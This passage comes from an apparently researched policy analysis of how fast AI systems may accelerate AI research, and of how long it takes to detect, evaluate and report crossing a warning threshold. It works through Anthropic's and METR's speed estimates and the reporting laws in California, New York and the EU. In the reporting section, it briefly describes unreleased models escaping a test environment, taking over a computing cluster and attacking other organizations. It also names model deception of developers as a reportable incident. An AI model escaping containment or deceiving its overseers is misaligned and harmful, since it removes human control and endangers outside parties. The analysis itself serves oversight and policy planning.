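This is the runaway curve from the simple model, with the runaway date set at 12 months. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and expects software to eventually reach a ceiling very far above today's level. The pace would reach 5x after about seven months on the same curve, so a planner with an endpoint of 5x would have until roughly June 2027.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, in a statement that Häggström reproduces. He thinks it is more likely than not within three years.

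### How well does the extrapolation hold up?

Cotra's starting point may be wrong. METR's estimate of the speedup runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4x when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If a year's worth of progress raised the pace only from 1x to 1.4x, about half a doubling, then a full doubling would take two years' worth of progress. The runaway would come after about three years instead of one, and the pace would reach 5x after about 25 months instead of seven.

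Epoch AI's August 2026 finding of no recent speedup in its index points toward the slower version, although METR used a version of the same index for its Anthropic estimate. The two results may be compatible. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump from Anthropic's Mythos models, with otherwise steady progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. If he is right, outsiders who track public models will learn about an acceleration late. But if the jump was a one-off, Cotra has extrapolated from an event that won't repeat.

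AI also wasn't the only cause of the faster pace. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and Davidson believes some of the gain came from new training methods that made progress easier for a period. Because Cotra's year of progress includes some acceleration that AI didn't produce, a planner could reasonably expect the next doubling to need more than another year's worth of progress.

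The assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of progress is harder to test. If the next doubling still needed one year's worth, but each one after it needed twice as much as the one before, every doubling would take six months. The pace would reach 4x after six months, 8x after a year and 16x after 18 months. Progress would no longer run away, but the pace would still reach 5x after about eight months, compared with seven in Cotra's version. For an endpoint of 5x, the difference is only about a month, which is a reason not to spend too much effort on whether progress could truly run away. How much progress the next doubling needs matters far more. If it needed two years' worth, and the requirement kept doubling from there, the pace would reach 5x only after about 16 months.

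A shortage of computing power would matter much more if it came early. If the pace leveled off at 4x, it would never reach a 5x endpoint, and nothing in METR's public evidence rules this out. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of AI research itself, without improving as fast at anything else. That would lengthen the window for dangers that depend on broader abilities, but it would do little to lengthen it for hacking, which is also easy to check.

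Cotra's 12-month estimate is therefore best used as one plausible fast case. It is based on one company and one doubling, and the most natural corrections lengthen the window. But a correction that applies only after the next doubling barely changes the early part of the curve.

### From forecasts to a median and a 10th percentile

A planner needs a distribution of windows, because a single number doesn't show how much could go wrong. The usual way to make one is to give each uncertain input a range, run the model many times with different values from those ranges, and sort the resulting windows from shortest to longest. The median is the middle window, and a tenth of the runs have windows shorter than the 10th percentile.

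The five values of m in the table above give a small example. If they are equally likely, the median time to a 32-fold gain is 8.7 months, and one run in five takes only 3.4 months. Two of the five runs never reach a runaway, so the average time to one doesn't exist, but percentiles can still be used, and the median is 17 months.

The range of expert opinion can also be used in place of a model. In a November 2026 debate (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, who is much more skeptical of fast timelines, put it at around 20%, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Someone who used only Erdil's median would plan for a 13-year window and overlook the roughly 20% chance that it is shorter than about two years.

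If a planner gives the two men equal weight, the chance before 2029 is at least 35%, and the median falls after the end of 2028 unless Kokotajlo's figure is 80% or higher. For the short end, the planner can use the 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give for a similar milestone before 2028. At half weight, this estimate contributes 17% to 33% even if skeptics put the chance in 2027 at zero, so the 10th percentile falls within 2027. Cutting that weight to one-fifth still leaves 7% to 13%, which puts the 10th percentile close to the end of that year.

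As of December 2026, a planner who takes both camps seriously would use a median window of more than two years and a 10th percentile of about one year or less. Both figures assume the window ends when AI outperforms every human expert, and most responses would have to be in force well before that. A planner with an earlier endpoint would need to recalculate both figures, and to do so again whenever the forecasts change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel describes expecting superintelligence to take most of a decade, then, after three months of new evidence, expecting it by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

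## Measuring the evaluation delay

AI progress can pass a warning threshold months before anyone can show that it has. Part of this evaluation delay is the wait for the next measurement. Evaluators also have to average the pace of progress over some period, and if that period began before the acceleration did, the slower months lower the average. Test scores are noisy, so one high score may not convince anyone. If the threshold applies only to acceleration that AI causes, evaluators also have to establish the cause, and others may then want to review their conclusion.

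A planner can calculate the averaging delay exactly, and it is often the longest of these.

### How long an averaging rule takes to fire

A trailing-window rule fires when progress over a fixed past period exceeds a set amount. One example is Davidson's proposed 2x warning, which fires when a company takes 18 months or less to make software progress that would have taken three years at the 2020–23 pace.

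Suppose progress runs at 1x and then jumps to a speed multiple s. Let W be the length of the window in years, and P the amount of progress that fires the rule, in years at the baseline rate. At a time t after the jump, the window contains t years at the new speed and W − t years at the old one:

progress in the window = (W − t) + s × t = W + (s − 1) × t

The rule fires when this reaches P, so:

t = (P − W) / (s − 1)

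If the rule fires at three years of progress in 18 months, P − W is 1.5, so the delay is 1.5/(s − 1) years. After a jump to 2x, the rule doesn't fire until the fast progress fills the whole window, which takes 18 months.

Davidson also has a shorter rule, one year of progress in six months, with a delay of 0.5/(s − 1) years. Anthropic's policy falls between the two. According to a note that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, quote from it, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth in one year. The delays in months are:

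| Rule | Jump to 2x | Jump to 3x | Jump to 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' progress in 18 months | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Two years' progress in 12 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| One year's progress in six months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Davidson wants companies to measure their software progress every two months. The rule's condition might be met just after a measurement, so waiting for the next one can lengthen the delay by up to two months, or one month on average. This makes little difference to an 18-month delay, but after a jump to 5x it could more than double the delay of the six-month rule.

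None of these rules ever fires if the pace settles just below 2x. At a steady 1.9x, for example, 18 months contain only 34 months of progress, and the rule requires 36.

Real acceleration will probably build gradually rather than in one jump. In the invented forecast from earlier sections, the pace rises from 1.2x today to 2x in month 6 and 5x in month 12. Suppose it rises evenly between the quarterly figures and had been at 1.2x for some time before today. After the pace passes 2x, the six-month rule takes about two and a half months to fire and the 18-month rule takes six. The 18-month rule therefore fires in month 12, when the pace is 5x and it is too late for a pause to work.

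### What the shorter rule gives up

Davidson wanted a long window to guard against lucky runs, but a long window also reduces the effect of measurement error. Suppose the error in each capability score has a standard deviation equal to two months of baseline progress. The gain between two scores then has an error of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 months. This makes the estimated pace uncertain by about 0.16x over an 18-month window and 0.47x over a six-month window.

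If the true pace is a steady 1.5x and the errors follow a bell curve, the 18-month rule gives a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand checks. The six-month rule gives a false alarm in about one in seven, or nearly once a year with checks every two months. Even at a true pace of 1x, the six-month rule would go off in about one in 60 checks.

Davidson therefore allows the six-month rule only when it is "highly likely" that AI is the cause, while for the 18-month rule it only has to be plausible. He reasons that a company that knows why it sped up doesn't have to wonder whether it was lucky. This addresses lucky runs of discoveries, but a company with inaccurate scores can be certain that AI is helping its researchers and still misjudge how much its models have improved. Establishing the cause also takes time, which offsets some of the time the shorter window saves.

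### Comparing each new model with an earlier one

Davidson's rules need regular measurements from inside a company. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that outsiders could run on any company, and in July 2026 they proposed one with three steps:

1. Measure capability with a benchmark that has several years of scores and is not close to its maximum. They use Epoch AI's index, the ECI.
2. Fit a trend to the company's scores over a fixed past period. Its slope, r0, is the baseline in points per year. The period must stay fixed, because a moving baseline would rise along with the acceleration and could hide it.
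3. Compare the company's newest frontier model with an earlier one that came out at least three months before. Divide the gain in score by the time between the two releases. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least five times r0.

They tried this on Claude Mythos, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index when the company published its system card on April 7, 2026. The previous frontier model, Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which came out on November 24, 2025, and scored 145:

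(161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 days = 43.6 points a year

Anthropic's scores had risen 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new pace was 2.66 times that, well short of five times. This result depends on only four scores, which Anterola and colleagues took from a PDF with some loss of precision. A two-point error in the Opus 4.5 score would change the multiple to 2.3 or 3.0.

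This is also a trailing-window rule, with a window of at least three months. After a jump to 5x it needs three months of fast progress, and after a jump to 9x it needs six weeks. But nobody can take the reading until the company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date a model first became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date, and a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. The reading also describes past progress, because the gains in the newest model came before that model could help with research. The current pace may already be higher.

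They intend 5x as a minimum that every large company has already accepted in some form. To show this, they compare how much extra progress different thresholds allow. Anthropic's policy uses 2x for a year, which allows (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress. They read OpenAI's as 5x for three months, which allows (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months. The totals match, but a company that settled at 4x would make four years of progress every year without ever crossing the 5x threshold.

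The Mythos scores also show how much the averaging period affects measured acceleration. Anthropic's pace was 2.66x the baseline over those 134 days, well above a twofold threshold. But if the rest of the year before April 7 ran at the baseline rate, the yearly average was only 1.6x. Had the pace then stayed at 2.66x, the yearly average would have reached 2x around July 1.

### Was AI the cause?

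Davidson expects the cause of a speedup to be "pretty obvious" to people inside the company. Where it isn't, he suggests randomized trials and staff surveys. METR's experience since then suggests that neither reliably gives a quick answer.

METR found in a trial that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. It started a larger trial that August. Six months later, it decided that the new data were unreliable, for reasons given in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). More and more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. And it could not reliably measure how long each task took when developers ran several AI agents at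 once.

A company that had waited for this trial to identify the cause would have lost half a year without finding it. Trials also get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because they need people who are willing to work without it.

Surveys are much faster but less trustworthy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the survey's framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

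Answers also vary widely between people. On the forum LessWrong, wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The mean is so far above the median because some people gave very high figures, so the result depends heavily on whether those figures are credible.

Records of completed work don't depend on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. On July 8, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

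Kwa published just over a week after the quarter ended, which is about as quick as an evaluation gets. But Kwa's 2x measures researchers' output, and overall progress speeds up by less. Under the previous section's assumptions, where labor and experiments matter equally and software supplies half of all progress, doubling researchers' output speeds up software progress by √2, or about 1.4x, and overall progress by only 1.2x. A planner who took Kwa's 2x for the speed multiple would issue the warning far too early.

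Evaluators can also try to rule out other causes. If computing power and staff grew no faster than before, AI becomes a more likely explanation, but not the only one, as Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He quotes Epoch AI's finding that progress on its index nearly doubled in 2024, at least 18 months before he thinks AI was helping researchers much. He suspects that companies were scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point, which would speed up progress only for a while. A speedup that had little to do with AI could therefore have come close to triggering a twofold threshold in 2024, if the threshold had no condition about the cause.

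Anterola and colleagues see a case for dropping the condition that AI be the cause anyway. Faster progress, whatever its cause, gives society less time to prepare for AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons. Davidson likewise thinks many of his protective measures may be needed even if something else is the cause. Dropping the condition would remove the delay for attribution but lead to more alarms like the one in 2024. The cause matters most for the forecast, because a speedup that doesn't come from AI is less likely to lead to further speedups. So a company could respond to the speedup first and determine its cause before deciding on expensive measures.

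### When the tests run out

Capability tests were supposed to avoid most of these delays. Davidson's example is a set of ten research tasks. If AI can't do five of them on its own, the company can argue that it won't accelerate progress by much. The result is available as soon as someone has tested the model, and nobody has to average measurements or find a cause.

However, a test is reassuring only if AI fails it. Davidson recommends preparing a harder test as AI gets close to passing the current one. A passed test can lead straight back to the slow methods, because if the company still doubts that the AI could accelerate research much, he suggests a pause while a few employees use the model in a trial. If the company then goes ahead, he recommends that it review the decision every month for six months.

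According to a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. The tests could no longer rule out a dangerous acceleration, so the question became how fast progress was going.

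Saturation can also make progress look slower than it is, because once models near the top of a test, further improvements barely raise their scores. A composite such as the ECI keeps working as long as some of its tests are still hard, but this requires someone to keep adding new ones. Anterola and colleagues warn that the choice of tests could affect the results.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

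Anthropic's policy has two conditions. In the April 2026 version, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automating research is a substantial part of the reason. The version in force since July, as Cotra summarizes it, instead compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

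Both conditions are fairly easy to meet. The word "expect" allows the company to act on a forecast without collecting a full year of data, and the cause only has to be plausible. In theory, Anthropic's evaluation delay could therefore have been very short.

Anthropic published its risk report for the period up to July 15 on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarized the public version the same day. AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

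*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is the best argument for its public wording. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

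No available method can distinguish 1.97x from 2x. The public statement may have been accurate, but it presented a very close result as a clear one. Anthropic itself considered it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, and anyone who relied on the public statement had no way to know that.

METR's staff had begun work inside the company two days before the report came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

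More information came out while they worked. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the phrase, doesn't give the company's reasoning. Such filings are meant to warn investors of risks, so "may" doesn't commit Anthropic to a forecast. Still, in less than three months, the company's public position had changed from "not yet" to "may imminently".

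### What METR found

METR published its assessment on November 5. It compared growth in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| Estimate | Speed multiple |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4x |

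METR rounded this to probably 2x on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The confidence interval covers the noise within one method. The third row of the table shows that the choice of method adds at least as much uncertainty, which more data from the same source would not remove. METR says the result may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

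Evaluators' access to unreleased models also makes a difference. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card, for a Haiku model, estimated the speedup at about 1.7x, and that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9x.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This assessment clearly meets Anthropic's condition that a substantial role for AI be plausible.

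The change in the policy's wording matters more. If METR's central figures are right and the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and progress without it would have run at about 1.18x the historical pace. The April version of the policy compares the actual pace with that counterfactual, which gives 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6x. The July version compares it with the historical pace, which gives 1.9x if METR's baseline period is the right one. On these figures, the company is well short of the threshold under the April version and almost at it under the July version.

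Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help show both the speed of progress and its cause. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster.

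On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the models Anthropic had in July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low.

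Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's report and the July policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The public numbers alone don't establish this, since the central estimate is slightly below 2x and the interval reaches down to 1.5x. Her case is stronger if the pace rose during the year. The current pace would then be above 2x even though the 12-month average is 1.9x, and "observe or expect" would surely cover that. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is hard to defend as a description of the evidence unless the company thinks METR's figures are too high, as it thought its own estimate was in the summer.

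### How long did the evaluation take?

METR published on November 5, 113 days after the risk report's July 15 cutoff. Its work inside the company began 28 days after the cutoff and lasted 78 days, and publication took another seven. At 1.9x acceleration, Anthropic would have made about seven months of baseline progress in those 113 days.

The 113 days is a rough guide, mainly because nobody knows when Anthropic crossed 2x, or whether it did. July 15 is only when Anthropic stopped collecting material for its report. METR's yearly average of 1.9x fits very different histories. If the pace jumped to 1.9x in October 2025 and stayed there, Anthropic never reached 2x. If it rose evenly from 1x to 2.8x over the 12 months, Anthropic crossed 2x in early May, about six months before METR's finding.

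The length of the delay also depends on who makes the assessment. Anthropic had already called a crossing plausible in its private report, and it published the public version 30 days after the cutoff, so its own delay after July 15 was at most a month. METR took longer to reach much the same conclusion about the July models, but as an outside organization it had to learn how the company works, and it was mainly studying the pace up to October. A second assessment could be faster. The last week, between the end of METR's work at the company and publication, arguably belongs to the reporting delay.

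After 113 days, METR had judged only that a crossing was plausible, so anyone who required proof would still be waiting. When evaluators fit a trend to evenly spaced scores, the error in the slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power of 1.5. Halving METR's interval would therefore take about 19 months of data instead of 12, even if the baseline were known perfectly. If the central estimate didn't move, the new interval would run from roughly 1.7x to 2.4x and would still include 2x. When the true pace is this close to the threshold, evaluators who require near-certainty may not get an answer until the pace is well past the threshold.

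The standard of proof is therefore one of the biggest influences on the evaluation delay, and institutions can choose it in advance. Anthropic could have started its response in August if it only needed evidence that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, but the public evidence in November still fell just short of a central estimate of 2x.

A rough planning figure for the delay is the time a jump takes to meet Davidson's six-month rule, plus one month for the average wait between measurements and three months for an outside review like METR's. Confirming a jump to 3x then takes about seven months, and confirming a jump to 2x takes ten. With a one-month internal review instead, the delays fall to five and eight months. All four are longer than the three months in the invented example at the start.

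The stages can overlap, though. If the review starts as soon as a reading passes 1.5x, the reviewers can learn how the company works and look into causes while the average is still rising. After a jump to 3x, the six-month average passes 1.5x in six weeks, and the review could be half finished when the average reaches 2x. But noise will trigger some reviews that find nothing.

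## Estimating the reporting delay

Once evaluators find that AI progress has passed a warning threshold, the news has to reach someone with authority to act. This may take a day if that person runs the company, but months if they are a government official, because most reporting rules cover accidents or product releases rather than a gradual rise in the speed multiple.

### The shortest deadlines are for incidents

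California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
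- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions but allows only 72 hours for reporting. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it has learned enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

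The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025, draft guidance). The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the detailed deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The two-day limit applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure and starts when the company becomes aware of the problem, according to the Dutch organization ALLAI (2025). The law firm BCLP gives a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

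A company whose research has gradually doubled in speed has had none of these incidents, so it could meet all of these deadlines without telling anyone about the speedup.

### The quarterly summary

Both state laws also require periodic reports, which could reveal a slow acceleration. Every three months, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The company can propose a different reasonable schedule. In New York the state office must agree to the change, while California requires only written notice.

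Even here, the company doesn't have to report the speed multiple. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a company thinks its research has doubled in speed but the risk of such an incident is still low, it could send a summary that leaves out the doubling. IFP confirms that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research.

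The wait for the next summary averages a month and a half and can last up to three months. A fixed calendar works worse as progress speeds up. At 5x, 15 months of baseline progress happen in the three months between summaries.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a way around this. It describes a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at everything, but its reporting rules would also suit a private company. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list, and whenever effective compute had grown by a fixed factor. For comparison, OpenAI's safety framework at the time called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

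If effective compute grows fourfold a year at the baseline rate, a rule that requires a report at every doubling produces one every six months. At 3x the baseline rate, it produces one every two months, with no change to the rule.

### From the state office to someone who can act

The summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither law lets these offices pause a company's research because it has sped up, so the reporting delay continues until the finding reaches someone who can.

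No deadline applies to this step. New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and reports from employees to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Both states also exempt the summaries from public records requests, so journalists are unlikely to shorten the delay.

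An employee could go directly to a federal authority. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. IFP thinks this could apply to automated research. But someone who knows only that the pace has doubled would probably not meet that standard, and planners can't count on an employee reporting by a particular time.

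IFP's proposals would shorten the reporting route. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to place staff inside the leading AI companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. A research team's finding could then reach the top of government in two steps.

CRITIC, a system described by Hastings-Woodhouse, is a precedent for a fast line of this kind. US agencies have used it since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. But officials had already agreed on which messages were urgent enough to send, and there is no such agreement about a reading of 1.5x.

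### Models that stay inside the company

Other reporting duties begin only when a company releases a model. In California and New York, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, other than outside evaluators who are testing it. Companies that sign the EU code must submit a safety report before they put a model on the market.

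A model can do a great deal of research before its release report is due. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it to double the pace of its AI research, and releases it in May. In those four months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in eight at the baseline pace. If it never releases the model, the release report is never due.

The federal arrangement has the same weakness. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework includes any questions about the speed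 of companies' research.

Incident rules don't reliably close this gap. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked other organizations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IFP says neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The software progress that a planner most wants to hear about can let developers train new models with less computation, so the laws may not cover those models.

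Two bills before Congress would help. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to send the Commerce Department periodic, confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the information would not have to go through a state office first. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to making acceleration itself reportable, because it would cover an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But if regulators read "unprompted" strictly, the bill would not cover most of today's speedup, which comes from models that employees have told to do research.

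| Duty | Deadline | What starts the clock | Would it cover a slow speedup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | discovery | no |
| New York incident report (from 2027) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | determination or reasonable belief (discovery for the 24-hour limit) | no |
| EU code incident report | 2 to 15 days | awareness | no |
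| State summaries of internal-use risk | every 3 months by default | the calendar | only if the company links it to catastrophic risk |
| State release reports | by release | release to third parties | only if the company links it to catastrophic risk |
| EU model report | before release | placing on the market | not before release |
| US voluntary framework | access up to 30 days before release | planned release | unknown |

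### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators offer a second channel, which doesn't depend on a release or an accident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

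Anthropic can't veto the six METR employees' reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of its own findings depended heavily on the missing material. An official who reads such a disclosure at least knows that more evidence exists and can ask for it.

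These terms are much better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. A company with that right can delay an unwelcome finding indefinitely.

OpenAI has since loosened its terms too. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. A planner should allow for some delay, since evaluators who depend on a company for access may find such requests hard to refuse.

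Redactions could be a bigger problem for acceleration than for other risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted the October assessment of research speed much more heavily, because evidence about speed can also help rivals.

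Confidential reports to the government would avoid much of this conflict, because companies would not reveal their methods to competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments build such a system, and their candidate metrics include how companies divide their computing power and how much they spend on it compared with labor. They suggest that governments could collect the figures as industry-wide totals, which would protect companies further but could hide acceleration at a single company. If one company reached 3x while four others of equal size stayed at 1x, the average would be only 1.4x.

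### Reporting early, before a pause is justified

A company will be reluctant to report a reading if the report could immediately stop its work. Officials may also hesitate to ask for early readings if they would have to take drastic action in response. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability below the threshold for pausing, with "a significant buffer" between them.

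She doesn't say how large the buffer should be, but we can estimate its size from the delays. In the invented forecast from earlier sections, the pace reaches 1.5x in month 3 and 2x in month 6. If officials want to consider a pause at 2x, and a finding takes three months to reach them, the company has to start reporting at 1.5x. Reporting at that level wouldn't commit anyone to a pause, so companies and skeptics should find it easier to accept.

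Companies could adopt such a rule without a new law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to notify the government within a week of a 1.5x reading, California's attorney general could enforce that promise. A company that materially changes its framework, for example by rewording a threshold, must publish and justify the change within 30 days, but the law sets no deadline for announcing that the company has crossed the threshold.

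### Low, central and high estimates

The channels operate in parallel, so the reporting delay is the time until one of them gives an official enough evidence to act.

The estimates below for the quarterly summaries add the wait for the next summary (none, a month and a half, or three months) to the time needed to forward it (two weeks, one month, or three months). The forwarding times are guesses.

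Documents published with model releases could disclose a speedup sooner. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos came out about two months apart on average, so the typical wait between a finding and the next release would be roughly a month. But a company can leave the speedup out of these documents or stop releasing models.

For embedded evaluators, the low estimate is one week, the time METR took to publish after finishing its work at Anthropic. The central and high estimates add time for disputes over redactions, requests for delay and an official's need to see the missing evidence.

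One month is a reasonable central estimate of the reporting delay if a company has embedded evaluators who are free to publish. If it has no such evaluators and can't be counted on to volunteer the information, planners should use two and a half months. At 2x acceleration, the extra month and a half of delay equals three months of progress at the baseline rate.

| Channel | Low | Central | High | Legal limit or estimate |
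|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff to its leaders | 1 day | 1 week | 3 months | estimates, except that 3 months is California's legal limit for passing anonymous safety disclosures to directors |
| Incident report to the first agency | 1 day | 3 days | 15 days | legal limits in California and New York; the EU code's 2 to 15 days bind only its signatories; a slow speedup doesn't qualify |
| Quarterly summary, forwarded to an official who can act | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 6 months | estimates, built on the legal default of one summary every 3 months |
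| Next release document | none | 1 month | no limit | estimates; the law requires a report at release but not the speed multiple |
| Embedded evaluator | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | estimates; the low figure is from METR's October assessment |

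## Estimating deliberation and implementation time

Once a finding reaches someone with authority to act, that person has to decide on a response and then put it into force. No government has yet had to respond to a measured acceleration in AI research, so the best guide is how long governments have taken to respond to comparable problems.

The time between a decision and its taking effect is usually easy to measure. Deliberation time is harder, because in most episodes it could be measured from either an early warning that a few specialists took seriously or a later event that nobody could ignore. Governments look much faster when it is measured from the event. A warning threshold is supposed to work like the early warning, so planners need both figures.

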